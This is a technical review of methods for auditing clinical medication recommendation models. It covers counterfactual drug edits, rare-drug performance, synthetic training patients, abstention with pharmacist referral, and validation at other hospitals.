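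In tests on Parkinson's patients at a Korean hospital, PACE-RAG reached an F1 of 80.84%, compared with 80.06% for repeating the drug list from the patient's previous visit. The gap was wider on MIMIC-IV, at 47.22% to 40.57%. In another comparison on the Parkinson's data, F1 was 81.01% when the system retrieved similar patients and 69.41% when it retrieved clinical guidelines. Guidelines may be too general for these decisions, as Huh and colleagues argue. But the retrieved patients came from the same hospital as the test patients, so their records could reflect the hospital's prescribing habits as well as its clinical experience.

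| Model | Where co-prescription enters | What the auditor can edit |
|---|---|---|
| GAMENet | Drug graph and the patient's earlier prescriptions | A link in the graph, or a drug at an earlier visit |
| Carmen | Weighted co-prescription table | The pair's entries in the table |
| COGNet | Drug graph, earlier prescriptions and drugs already chosen | A link, an earlier drug, or a drug on the partial list |
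| HI-DR | Weighted graph, prescriptions from similar visits and drugs already chosen | A link's weight, a retrieved prescription, or a drug on the partial list |
| PACE-RAG | The patient's drug history and similar patients' prescriptions | The drug history, or the retrieved cases |

An auditor can test a graph or table in two ways. One is to delete a link from the finished model and recalculate the scores, which measures how much that model relies on the link. The other is to retrain the model without the link, which shows whether it can learn the same pattern elsewhere. A large effect in the first test and none in the second suggests that the pattern will survive unless the developer also changes the training data.

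A model with no drugs in its input and no co-prescription table can still learn an order set indirectly. If a hospital uses the set for ventilated patients, the model can learn to recommend the set's drugs from the procedure code for ventilation. Removing a companion drug won't reveal this, so the auditor should also test the codes that go with the order set.

### Removing and swapping drugs

For the heparin example, the auditor starts with records of patients who have a bleeding stomach ulcer and are on heparin. The ulcer is the indication for the acid suppressant. The auditor notes the model's score for the acid suppressant on each original record, then makes three edits, each starting from the original.

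The first edit removes heparin from the current orders, earlier drug lists and notes, but keeps the ulcer. It also has to remove the clotting tests that doctors order to monitor heparin, because a model may infer the drug from them. A model that has learned the indication should still give the acid suppressant a high score after this edit.

The second edit keeps heparin but removes the ulcer, including the diagnosis code and any related endoscopy, transfusion or description of the bleeding. If the score stays high, a clinician should check whether the patient has another reason for acid suppression, such as prolonged ventilation. If there is none, the model is recommending a drug without an indication.

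In the third edit, the auditor keeps the ulcer and replaces heparin with another drug from the same order set, such as a laxative. If the score fell in the first test, the model may have been responding to heparin's bleeding risk, which can be a reason to protect the stomach, or using heparin as a sign of the order set. A laxative does not increase the risk of bleeding, so if it restores the score, the model is probably using both drugs as signs of the order set. The auditor should also try an equally common drug from outside the set, since the score might recover simply because the record again contains the usual number of drugs.

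Comparing odds is better than comparing raw scores, because a score near 1 has little room to rise. A score *s* has odds of *s*/(1 − *s*). A fall from 0.98 to 0.90 looks smaller than a fall from 0.60 to 0.45, but the first cuts the odds from 49 to 9 and the second only from 1.5 to 0.82. The auditor should also count how many recommendations cross the model's threshold, since a clinician would see those changes.

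If a model builds a list one drug at a time, as COGNet does, the auditor can give it the same partial list with and without heparin and compare the acid suppressant's probability at the next step. This comparison needs a correction, because removing heparin from the list makes it a candidate again, which lowers the other drugs' probabilities. Suppose the acid suppressant has a probability of 0.40 with heparin on the list. When heparin is removed, it gets a probability of 0.30 as a candidate, and the acid suppressant's probability falls to 0.28. Dividing 0.28 by the 0.70 left after excluding heparin gives 0.40 again, so the whole drop came from competition with heparin.

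Language models need a different control because their answers can depend on where a fact appears in the text. In 137 cases in *RxEval*, two Gemini models chose a drug to which the patient had a recorded allergy. When Chen and colleagues repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the models no longer chose such a drug in 117 of these cases, even though the repetition added no new information. An auditor should therefore delete an unrelated drug and shuffle the order of the drug list, to measure how much the score varies for reasons other than heparin.

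### Reading the score changes

The following results are invented. They show the average score for the acid suppressant in three models, using the same 200 records.

| Edit | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Remove heparin, keep the ulcer | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Remove the ulcer, keep heparin | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Replace heparin with a laxative from the order set | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
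| Replace heparin with a common drug from outside the set | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Remove an unrelated drug | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The three models are indistinguishable before any edit. Model A relies on the ulcer and hardly responds to heparin. In Model B, removing heparin divides the odds by about seven, while removing the ulcer divides them by less than two. Adding the laxative after removing heparin reverses most of the drop in odds, but adding the drug from outside the order set does not. We would expect this pattern from a model that has learned the order set.

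Model C also scores the acid suppressant lower without heparin, but the laxative makes no difference. It responds to something specific to heparin, plausibly the risk of bleeding. A clinician may well decide that this response is correct. An auditor who made only the first edit would have flagged both B and C.

Another reason a changed score does not prove an error is that a drug can be evidence of a condition that nobody coded. Insulin on the drug list suggests diabetes even if the diagnosis is missing, so recommending a drug for diabetic kidney disease may be reasonable. The auditor can check this by adding the missing diagnosis to the record and repeating the test. If the companion drug no longer affects the score, the model was probably using it as a substitute for the diagnosis.

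An unchanged score doesn't prove the model is safe either. If heparin and a laxative from the same order set are both on the record, either one may be enough to keep the score high, so removing them one at a time would show no effect. The auditor should therefore also remove all the drugs in the order set together, except the one being scored.

The edits can also produce records that are rare in practice, such as a patient with a large clot in the lung and no anticoagulant. A model may behave erratically on such a record because it had few similar ones to learn from. A useful check is to compare scores from the edited records with scores from real patients who have an ulcer and no heparin, matched to the original group on age, diagnoses and ward. If the scores differ widely, the edited records are a poor guide to how the model scores real patients.

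### What published removal experiments have measured

Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*, adapted a language model, LAMO, to recommend medications. LAMO answers yes or no for one candidate drug at a time. Its input includes diagnosis and procedure codes, information from the previous visit, and four parts of the clinical note: the history of the present illness, past medical history, allergies and the drugs the patient was taking on admission. The researchers removed each part of the note in turn from the trained model's input.

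Removing the list of admission drugs reduced accuracy the most. Removing the history of the present illness also reduced it considerably, while removing past medical history or allergies had little effect. Zhao and colleagues then looked at drugs on which the model had zero accuracy without notes or history. Many were psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants. Adding the notes improved accuracy on these drugs, and the admission list again had the most influence. The researchers explain that hospitals often leave chronic psychiatric conditions off the diagnosis list for the current admission, so the drug list may be the main sign of them.

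A sample record in the study shows why this is hard to interpret. The patient was taking the antidepressant Effexor (venlafaxine) with tamoxifen and three other drugs, but neither her diagnoses nor her past medical history mentions depression. Doctors also prescribe venlafaxine for hot flushes, a common side effect of tamoxifen. If a model scored venlafaxine higher because of the tamoxifen, it might have learned a sound clinical connection even though no recorded diagnosis supports it.

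The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of companion drugs, because the admission list can include the drug that the model is scoring. With venlafaxine on the list, the model can recommend it by continuing what the patient already takes. A more specific test would remove venlafaxine from the list and keep the other four drugs, then remove those four too. The difference between the two scores would measure the companions' effect.

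For several of the selected drugs, removing only the admission list hurt predictions more than removing the whole note. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to noise in the remaining text. Another possible reason is that a note without a drug list resembles that of a patient who takes no drugs at home, which makes an antidepressant less likely. An auditor who deletes text should therefore try more than one replacement, such as a blank field and a statement that the information is unavailable.

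*HiRef* (Chok, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the edit that removes the indication. The researchers removed from the training data the codes most strongly tied to each of three drug classes, then tested whether models could still recommend those classes. They removed a code if more than half of the visits with that code included the drug class, and more than 1% of the visits with the drug class included the code. Their own model has an advantage by design, because it uses the hierarchy of medical codes to connect an unfamiliar diagnosis to related ones.

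| Model | F1 for bronchodilators | F1 for antiepileptics | F1 for cardiac stimulants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMENet | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| SafeDrug | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Carmen | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| HiRef | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Chok and colleagues conclude that some of the other models struggled because they depend on correlations from training. The scores fit that explanation but don't establish it, since a model with a low score might have been poor at recommending that class even with all the codes. A better test is how far each model's score falls when the codes are removed. Carmen's score for antiepileptics also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41 around an average of 0.45.

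In the case that the researchers describe in detail, they treated compression of the brain as an unseen diagnosis and masked related entries, such as bleeding around the brain after an injury. HiRef still recommended an antiepileptic, while most of the other models did not. This is evidence that HiRef can infer a treatment from a related diagnosis, but it doesn't show how the model would respond if a drug that doctors often give with an antiepileptic were removed.

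HiRef also learns which links in its co-occurrence graph to discard, in order to suppress spurious ones. Many of the discarded links led to codes that occur with almost everything, including those for laxatives and potassium supplements. These codes are little help in predicting which treatment a patient needs. But there are good clinical reasons to prescribe laxatives with opioids and potassium with furosemide, so a link can be clinically justified even if it adds little to prediction.

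Removing the whole graph lowered HiRef's Jaccard score from 0.483 to 0.461 on MIMIC-III and from 0.499 to 0.468 on MIMIC-IV. This is a larger loss than HI-DR's, but HiRef's graph also links drugs to diagnoses and procedures, so the loss can't be attributed specifically to links between drugs.

### Wrong options that suit a slightly different patient

*RxEval* tests whether a model accounts for the patient details that make a drug right or wrong. For each correct drug, a language model writes out the reasoning from the patient's record to the prescription. It then ignores or changes one step and proposes the drug that would follow, which serves as a wrong option. In one example, imaging suggests pneumonia, and the patient has a penicillin allergy and severe kidney disease. Levofloxacin is correct, but amoxicillin-clavulanate would be a natural choice if the reasoning skipped the allergy.

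The benchmark has 1,547 questions about 584 patients, and each question has five such wrong options. A physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate for the patient and the rest debatable. Chen and colleagues tested 16 language models, whose F1 scores ranged from 45.18 to 77.10, compared with 31.26 for random guessing. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the best F1 score and selected exactly the right set of drugs in 46.10% of questions. GPT-5 did so most often, in 48.70%.

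These questions are harder to answer from prescribing habits alone than those in the usual benchmark, because a wrong option may be a standard treatment for the patient's disease. But a wrong answer doesn't show which part of the record led to it. A model that picks amoxicillin-clavulanate may have missed the allergy, or it may have favoured a drug that is often prescribed with another on the patient's list.

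Chen and colleagues removed parts of the input for one model, GPT-5-Mini. Its F1 fell from 71.3 to 62.9 without the patient's background, which includes allergies, chronic conditions and drugs taken at home. It fell to 63.9 without the record of events in hospital, which includes earlier drug orders, laboratory results, procedures and scans. The test removed all of these events together, so the fall to 63.9 doesn't measure the effect of the earlier drug orders alone.

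The benchmark also leaves out prescribing moments that contain only routine or continued orders. Its instructions for identifying routine orders mention standard clot prevention and laxatives given alongside other drugs. Excluding these moments makes sense for a test of clinical reasoning, but such orders are among the most likely to come from order sets. A model could therefore do well on *RxEval* and still add heparin or a laxative just because it is often prescribed with other drugs.

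An auditor can adapt the method to companion drugs. One question would describe a patient who is taking one drug from an order set and has no indication for another, and would offer the second drug as an option. A matching question would add only the indication. A model that selects the second drug both times is probably relying on something other than the indication. The auditor needs both questions because a model that doesn't select the drug in the first may be responding to the missing indication, or may rarely recommend that drug at all.

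None of these experiments removes one companion drug while keeping the indication, and then removes the indication while keeping the drug. A hospital that wants to know how much its own model depends on heparin has to run that comparison itself, which requires only the model, a set of records and a clinician to review the edits.

### Why attention weights do not settle the matter

Many recommenders use attention, which gives each item in the record a weight and adds up the items' vectors in proportion to those weights. Developers often offer the weights as a quicker way to see what the model relies on. Wu and colleagues say that COGNet's weights on earlier visits and drugs make the model easier to interpret, and Chok and colleagues consider HiRef's weights suitable for summaries shown to clinicians.

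An attention weight measures how much of an item's vector enters the sum at one point in the calculation. The item's effect on the recommendation also depends on what the vector contains. Suppose a model gives heparin a weight of 0.9 and a bleeding ulcer a weight of 0.1. If heparin's vector contributes 0 to the acid suppressant's score before weighting and the ulcer's contributes 5, the weighted contributions are 0 and 0.5, so the ulcer accounts for the whole effect despite its small weight.

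The weights are never negative, so they also don't show whether an input raises or lowers a drug's score. A penicillin allergy might have a large weight because it lowers the score for amoxicillin.

When COGNet chooses its next drug, it adds the result of the attention step to the vector of the drug it chose last, so that drug can influence the next choice even if its attention weight is zero. In HiRef, the attention weights in the co-occurrence graph belong to the codes and are the same for every patient, so you can't use them to explain why one patient received a recommendation and another with the same drug did not.

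Attention weights still help an auditor decide what to test. If a model consistently gives heparin a large weight when it recommends acid suppressants, the auditor should test that pair early. But a small weight is a poor reason to skip a pair that stands out in the hospital's records.

Written explanations have a similar weakness. PACE-RAG produces a summary that connects the recommended drugs to the patient's symptoms and to similar cases, but only after choosing the prescription. In a blinded comparison with a simpler system that retrieves similar patients, three Parkinson's specialists preferred PACE-RAG's responses in 43% of cases and the simpler system's in 31%. This is some evidence that doctors find the explanations helpful. To find out whether a retrieved patient's prescription led to a recommendation, the auditor has to remove that patient from the retrieved cases and run the system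 again.

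## Checking rarely prescribed drugs and combinations

To test one companion drug on 200 records, an auditor needs 200 patients who took it. The whole dataset has fewer patients than that for some drugs and many combinations.

A recommender can fail on rarely prescribed drugs and combinations in two opposite ways. One is to repeat a rare combination that was an exception or a mistake. For example, doctors usually avoid giving the antibiotic linezolid with certain antidepressants because together they can cause a dangerous excess of serotonin, but they may accept the risk in an emergency. A model trained on a handful of such emergencies might propose the pair for a patient who has safer options.

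The opposite failure is never proposing a rare drug that a patient needs. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient whose record included a hormone antagonist, a type of drug used mainly against breast and prostate cancer. COGNet and RAREMed both left it out, although RAREMed was built with rare diseases in mind. They also added drug classes that were not on the record, seven for COGNet and six for RAREMed.

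The training loss helps to explain such omissions. Suppose a drug appears in 15 of 15,000 visits. A model that gives it a score of 0.001 at every visit has a total loss of about 119 on that drug, so even perfect predictions could reduce the loss by only about 119. For a drug in half of all visits, a constant score of 0.5 gives a loss of about 10,400, so better predictions can reduce the loss far more. The recommendation threshold makes omissions of rare drugs even more likely. If a rare diagnosis raises a patient's chance of receiving the rare drug 200-fold, from 0.1% to 20%, an accurate score would be 0.2, which is still below SafeDrug's threshold of 0.5.

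Co-prescription graphs can give more weight to links between rare drugs than to links between common ones. In COGNet's graph, a link weighs more when the two drugs have few other links. The weight is 0.01 for two drugs with 100 links each, but 0.25 for two rare drugs with four links each, even if the rare drugs were prescribed together in only one visit.

### How many visits support a combination

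Saxena and Shibata's version of MIMIC-III has about 15,000 visits and 145 drug classes, which form 10,440 possible pairs and 497,640 possible triples. At 20 classes per visit, each visit contains 1,140 triples, so the average triple should occur about 34 times. But common drugs account for most of those occurrences. The counts below assume that the drugs are unrelated.

| Share of visits with each drug | Expected visits with a given pair | Expected visits with a given triple |
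|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600 | 120 |
| 5% | 37.5 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 0.015 |

Suppose that two drugs occur together in four visits, and that a third drug follows in three of them. The observed share is 75%, but four visits are compatible with a wide range of true shares. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well for small samples, gives the limits as

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

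where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of visits and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 of 4, the interval runs from 30% to 95%. The third drug might follow in fewer than a third of such cases or in nearly all of them. For 12 of 16, the interval runs from just over 50% to 90%, and for 300 of 400 it narrows to between 71% and 79%.

A drug's absence is equally weak evidence. If the third drug follows in none of the four visits, the upper limit is still 49%.

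Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats each visit as independent. The usual MIMIC-III cohort contains only patients with more than one admission, so four visits may come from one or two people with the same doctor, which is why counting patients is better than counting visits.

### Why strong links arise by chance

If 28 unrelated drugs each appear in 15 of 15,000 visits, each of the 378 possible pairs has about a 1.5% chance of sharing at least one visit. Five or six pairs will do so by coincidence. A single shared visit gives a pair a lift of about 67, far higher than that of most pairs with a real clinical connection.

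The same thing happens with triples. Suppose 1,000 pairs of drugs each occur in four visits, and 20% of all patients receive a third drug for unrelated reasons. By chance, the third drug will appear in at least three of the four visits for about 27 of these pairs. An auditor who looks only at those 27 will see a drug that appears with the pair at least 75% of the time, against 20% elsewhere.

The usual remedy is a stricter test, which divides a 5% error rate by the number of triples to give a threshold of about one in ten million. In the example above, even a drug that follows the pair in all four visits would have a one in 625 probability of doing so by chance, so it could never pass. The stricter test therefore removes every real connection with so few patients, along with the coincidences. An auditor can look for the same link in a second set of patients, but for the rarest combinations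 there may be no such patients, and the auditor then has to rely on pharmacological knowledge.

### How recommenders score on rare drugs

Kang and colleagues provide the clearest measurements. They divided the 112 drug classes in their version of MIMIC-III into four groups of 28, from the least to the most frequent in the training set. They compared GenRxR, their language model that builds its list one drug at a time, with 14 other methods and averaged the scores within each group.

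| Jaccard score on MIMIC-III (%) | Rarest 28 | Second group | Third group | Most frequent 28 | All predictions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.1 | 14.1 | 26.5 | 54.8 | 49.1 |
| GAMENet | 2.4 | 9.4 | 23.6 | 55.7 | 51.0 |
| SafeDrug | 1.5 | 9.5 | 27.2 | 55.2 | 50.3 |
| RAREMed | 3.4 | 14.9 | 31.7 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
| COGNet | 10.2 | 22.2 | 32.8 | 59.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5, without further training | 5.7 | 13.7 | 15.9 | 33.5 | 29.6 |
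| GenRxR | 13.3 | 23.1 | 33.4 | 60.0 | 53.5 |

GAMENet scores about 2% on the rarest drugs and 56% on the most frequent. Its overall score of 51% doesn't reflect this gap, because frequent drugs make up most of the predictions. RAREMed has the best overall score in the table but reaches only 3.4% on the rarest group, well below COGNet and GenRxR.

GenRxR raises F1 for the rarest drugs from COGNet's 15.75% to 20.61%, a relative gain of 30.9%. Jaccard rises by 30.2%, or about three percentage points. This is a real advance, but performance is still poor. If precision and recall were both 21%, the model would miss about four in five prescriptions of these drugs, and about four in five of its proposals for them would be absent from the record.

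Kang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to GenRxR's use of the drugs it has already recommended, but common companion drugs can't have helped it choose rare ones. They train the model to list drugs from the rarest to the most common, so when it chooses a rare drug, the list contains only rarer ones. A wrong choice at the start can still influence every drug that follows.

### Synthetic patients can multiply a coincidence

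GenRxR is also trained on synthetic patients, 30 for each drug, generated by another language model, GPT-4o. To create each one, GPT-4o summarises the records of three randomly chosen patients who never received the drug, picks the one who could most plausibly have received it, and rewrites that patient's diagnoses, procedures and drugs to fit. For 112 drug classes, that gives about 3,360 synthetic patients, compared with roughly 4,200 real ones in a training set of the usual size.

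GPT-4o receives a list of elements to draw on: the 15 diagnoses, 15 procedures and 10 drugs with the highest relative risk for the target drug, where

relative risk = P(element | target drug) / P(element | no target drug).

In an invented example, four patients in the training set received amphotericin B, an antifungal that can lower blood potassium. All four also received potassium, as did 40% of other patients, so potassium has a relative risk of 1/0.4, or 2.5. Three of the four also received a medicated mouthwash because their ward routinely orders it, compared with only 2% of other patients. The mouthwash has a relative risk of 0.75/0.02, or 37.5, so it ranks far above potassium, although only potassium has a clinical connection to the antifungal.

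If GPT-4o then writes the mouthwash into all 30 synthetic records, the count rises from 3 of 4 to 33 of 34. The Wilson interval narrows from 30–95% to 85–99%, with no new evidence. Auditors should exclude synthetic patients from any count they use to judge a combination.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that relative risk may be unreliable for drugs prescribed to very few patients. As a safeguard, they instruct GPT-4o to ignore irrelevant elements and keep each record clinically consistent. This could work, since a language model trained on medical text may well leave out irrelevant items such as mouthwash.

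Their plausibility test can't show whether it does. They mixed 50 real records with 50 synthetic ones, and a licensed expert classified 45 of the 100 correctly, about as many as guessing would get, so the synthetic records evidently look realistic. But a spurious companion drug, such as a mouthwash, would easily pass this test, because copying it from real prescribing would make a record look more realistic.

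One of their published examples shows the strength and the weakness of the method. To justify a non-opioid painkiller for a woman giving birth, GPT-4o added an abnormal fetal heart rate, an induction of labour and a caesarean section to her record. It also followed sound practice by adding a laxative because she was taking an opioid. But a woman in labour can need a mild painkiller without having a caesarean, and many records like this one could lead a recommender to link the painkiller too closely to the operation.

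When GenRxR was trained without synthetic patients and without a preparatory step in which it learns to summarise records, its Jaccard score on the rarest drugs was 10.2%, the same as COGNet's. Adding only synthetic patients raised the score to 12.0%, and adding only the summarising step raised it to 12.3%. A developer who distrusts the synthetic patients could keep much of the gain by using the summarising step alone, but GPT-4o also writes those summaries, using the same lists of associated elements as for the synthetic patients.

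### Results by number of shared visits

Li and colleagues break down EviDrug's results by how often a drug and a diagnosis, rather than two drugs, occurred together in training. For each candidate drug, they find the patient's diagnosis that most often occurred with it and count the training visits that included both. They group the candidates by whether this count is 0, 1 to 2, 3 to 9, or 10 or more. Within each group, they compare the average precision of EviDrug with that of a version without its table of associations between codes and drugs. Average precision is higher when a model ranks the prescribed drugs above the others.

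With 10 or more shared visits, the table raised average precision by 0.0211 on MIMIC-IV, 0.0157 on NWICU (Northwestern, US) and 0.0122 on SICdb (Salzburg, Austria). Li and colleagues plot the other three groups without stating their gains, and conclude that the benefit depends on the number of shared visits. The top group ranges from 10 visits to many thousands, so its result doesn't establish that 10 are enough.

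EviDrug's handling of small counts also deserves a check. The model compares how common a diagnosis is with and without a drug, and adds a constant *b* to the counts so that it never divides by zero. For visits with the drug, the share becomes

(shared visits + *b*) / (visits with the drug + 2*b*).

Suppose *b* is 1 and a drug appears in four visits, none with the diagnosis. The share becomes 1/6 instead of 0. If the diagnosis occurs in 2% of other visits, it then appears about eight times as common with the drug as without it, even though the two never occurred together. Later stages of the model may learn to discount this. A developer can check by listing the associations for pairs with no shared visits.

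### Patients with rare diseases

Accuracy can also vary with how rare the patient's diseases are. *Leave No Patient Behind* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divided MIMIC-IV patients into five equal groups by how rare each patient's rarest diagnosis code was. Its model, RAREMed, scored a Jaccard of 0.4773 in the group with the most common codes and 0.4521 in the group with the rarest.

Before learning to recommend drugs, RAREMed trains on two tasks that involve only diagnoses and procedures. In one, it judges whether a list of diagnoses and a list of procedures belong to the same patient. In the other, it reconstructs a patient's codes from its own summary of them. Without these tasks, the two groups scored 0.4719 and 0.4410, a gap of 0.031. The tasks improved both scores and narrowed the gap to 0.025. Neither task uses prescriptions, so they don't multiply doubtful drug pairs the way synthetic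 patients can.

The 0.025 gap between patient groups and the much larger gap between rare and common drugs measure different things. If a patient has 12 drugs on record and the model recommends 11 of them but misses the only one that treats a rare disease, the Jaccard score is still 0.917. RAREMed can therefore perform almost equally well across patient groups by its own measure and still score 3.4% on the rarest drugs.

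Zhao and colleagues also found that patients with rarer codes tend to have more diagnoses and procedures, and to receive more drugs and rarer ones. This is partly because someone with 30 codes is more likely to have a rare one than someone with five. A rare code may also be an unusually specific description of an injury rather than a rare disease. A hospital that wants to know how well its model works for people with rare diseases therefore needs a clinical list of those diseases.

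### Whether rare combinations lead to unsafe proposals

There is strong evidence that recommenders miss rare drugs, but Saxena and Shibata's claim that they also turn rare combinations into unsafe proposals remains untested. GenRxR's drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate on MIMIC-III was 8.29%, close to the 8.26% in the recorded prescriptions, but this rate pools all drug pairs, so a few dangerous rare ones would hardly change it. Kang and colleagues themselves call for larger clinical reviews and for checks on conflicts between drugs and diseases.

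An auditor can test for this directly. A pharmacist would mark rare combinations in the training data that doctors used only as exceptions, such as linezolid with an antidepressant in an emergency. The auditor would then write records for similar patients without the emergency and count how often the model recommends the combination. If the developer retrains the model without the marked visits and it recommends the combination less often, those visits were probably the cause. In a retrieval system such as PACE-RAG, the auditor can delete the marked cases and run the system again instead of retraining.

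### Reporting, abstaining and referring to a pharmacist

A buyer should ask for precision and recall by frequency group, with the number of patients each figure is based on. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026) is a good model for this kind of reporting, though it covers the related task of suggesting clinical codes. Its simplest method put the correct code among its top ten suggestions in 7.7% of cases when the code appeared in one or two training notes, 16.6% for three to ten notes, and 43.9% for more than ten. The paper also gives the number of test cases in each group, from 1,641 to 8,429.

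The hospital then needs a minimum number of patients, below which the model makes no recommendation. Sixteen would be a defensible minimum for claiming that one drug usually accompanies another, because with a 75% share, the lower confidence limit passes one half at roughly 12 of 16 patients. A hospital might require far more patients for an anticoagulant than for a vitamin. No study has established a correct minimum for medication recommenders.

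Lowering the score threshold until rare drugs appear is a poor substitute for abstaining. *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate set of patients to choose a threshold that keeps the average error below a set tolerance. A missed drug counts as a smaller error if the list contains a close relative in the ATC classification. Tightening the tolerance from 0.35 to 0.125 raised recall from 0.551 to 0.813, but the average list grew from 12 drugs to 29 and precision fell from 0.522 to 0.315. A stricter version focused on each patient's worst omissions needed 63 drugs.

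Gu and colleagues tested only the 300 most frequent drug labels in MIMIC-IV, so the rarest drugs were not candidates. Their guarantee covers the average error over patients, and a model could meet it while failing a small group badly. Each rare group could have its own threshold, but with *n* patients to calibrate on, the method can't guarantee an average error below 1/(*n* + 1) (0.2 for four patients) without recommending every drug.

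The rule for abstaining should not depend on the model's own judgement. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites research in which medical language models often answered even when they could abstain. It also distinguishes asking for more information from handing the case to a clinician. If a laboratory result would show whether a rare drug is appropriate, the system should ask for it. If the problem is that only four past patients had the combination, more information about this patient won't supply the missing evidence, and a pharmacist should decide.

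Abstaining can also lead clinicians to undertreat. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model defers to the clinician recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message left more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working without AI did. The study used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so a real system would sometimes hide accurate ones.

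If a medication recommender omits a rarely prescribed drug, a clinician might read the omission as advice against it. The screen should display a notice that there are too few records to assess the drug, and the system should automatically refer the case to a pharmacist. A separate test is needed to find out whether this wording would prevent undertreatment.

Which cases the hospital sends depends partly on workload. A visit with 20 drugs contains 190 pairs. If each pair had a 1% chance of falling below the minimum count, and the chances were independent, about 85% of such visits would contain at least one pair below it. The hospital can narrow the rule to rare pairs that include a high-risk drug, or to rare pairs where removing one drug changes the model's score for the other.

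Rare diagnoses should trigger a referral too, whatever the model recommends. If the model never proposes a drug that a patient needs, its output won't look unusual, so a rule based only on its recommendations would miss that patient.

Under this procedure, the system will abstain most often for patients with rare diseases, who would get less automated help and perhaps wait longer for their prescriptions. Because the system scores so low on the rarest drugs, abstaining is still better than showing clinicians a confident guess, provided a pharmacist is available to review the case. The hospital should record how often the system abstains and how long the review takes, separately for patients with rare diseases. If the delays are long, hiring another pharmacist will help these patients more than lowering the minimum count.

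## Testing the model at other hospitals and in later years

The tests described so far need only one hospital's records. They can reveal that a model depends on a doubtful drug pair, but not how much that dependence matters elsewhere. To find that out, the auditor needs external validation, which means testing the model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. The auditor also needs to test the model on data from later years, because a hospital's order sets, stock lists and coding change.

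Tests at other hospitals or in later years are uncommon. Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, cite a review of 572 prediction studies in intensive care, in which only 84 studies (14.7%) used data from geographically distinct hospitals.

### Setting up the test

The auditor first has to translate the new hospital's codes into those the model uses. Chin, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the International Transferability of a Machine Learning Model*, converted the drug codes of two Boston hospitals to RxNorm, a standard US drug vocabulary, and then to ATC codes. Some records usually get lost in this step. Li and colleagues could match only about 75% of the drug records from Northwestern and 81% of those from Salzburg to a single third-level ATC class. A record lost from the patient's history leaves the model with less information, and one lost from the prescription used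 for scoring makes a correct recommendation of that drug count as a mistake. A pharmacist should therefore check the most common unmatched drugs.

Diagnoses and procedures can be a bigger problem. The Salzburg collection has only a main diagnosis for each patient and no procedures, and the Northwestern collection has no table of procedure codes. A model like SafeDrug, which uses both diagnoses and procedures, would have much less information about each patient than it did in training.

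Next, the auditor freezes the model, keeping its learned weights, list of candidate drugs and score threshold as they were at the training hospital. Even adjusting the threshold to the new hospital's records lets in some local information, so the auditor should report results for an adjusted version separately. With a retrieval system such as PACE-RAG, the auditor also has to limit searches to the original hospital's patients. Otherwise, the system can copy the new hospital's prescribing without any retraining.

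Every patient from the test hospital has to stay out of the training data. If a developer pools 200 hospitals and splits the patients at random, each hospital's habits end up on both sides of the split. It's better to leave out one hospital at a time and report each result, since an average can hide a hospital where the model does badly. For later years, the developer trains on records up to a cut-off date, and the auditor tests on each following year, leaving out patients who also appear in the training data. (A hospital can repeat this comparison after launch to monitor drift.)

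A model's score at a new hospital means little without a comparison. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) recommend also training a model on the new hospital's own data. They used 334,812 intensive-care stays from the US, the Netherlands and Switzerland to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis, and measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A sepsis model trained on eICU, a collection from more than 200 US hospitals, scored 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, so it seemed to transfer without loss. But a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 on MIMIC-IV. Other models lost accuracy more obviously, by as much as 0.21. Training on several collections together usually did about as well as training on the best single one. These models predict events, so the falls may differ in size for drug recommendations.

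A second comparison is between the model and a fixed list of common drugs recommended to every patient. Chen, Rui and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-label auxiliary decision-making model for pharmacotherapy of ischemic stroke*, trained a recommender on 7,335 stroke patients at one Chinese hospital and tested it on a random 30% of them. It chose among eight drug classes and reached an F1 of 0.87. At this hospital, 98.9% of patients received antiplatelet drugs, 97.5% neuroprotective drugs and about 74% vasodilators. Recommending those three classes to every patient also gives a pooled F1 of about 0.87. Only 12.1% of patients received a statin, although statins are a standard treatment after many strokes in other countries. Both the model and the fixed list would probably do worse at a hospital with different prescribing habits.

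### Separating coding, patients and prescribing

Suppose a frozen model's average F1 falls from 0.60 at Hospital A, where it was developed, to 0.42 at Hospital B. The codes may carry less information at B, its patients may differ from A's, or its doctors may treat similar patients differently.

Coding is the easiest of these to isolate, because the auditor can change the codes without changing the patients or their prescriptions. If Hospital B records only a main diagnosis and no procedures, the auditor deletes the procedures and the other diagnoses from Hospital A's test records and reruns the frozen model. Any fall in F1 then comes from the missing codes.

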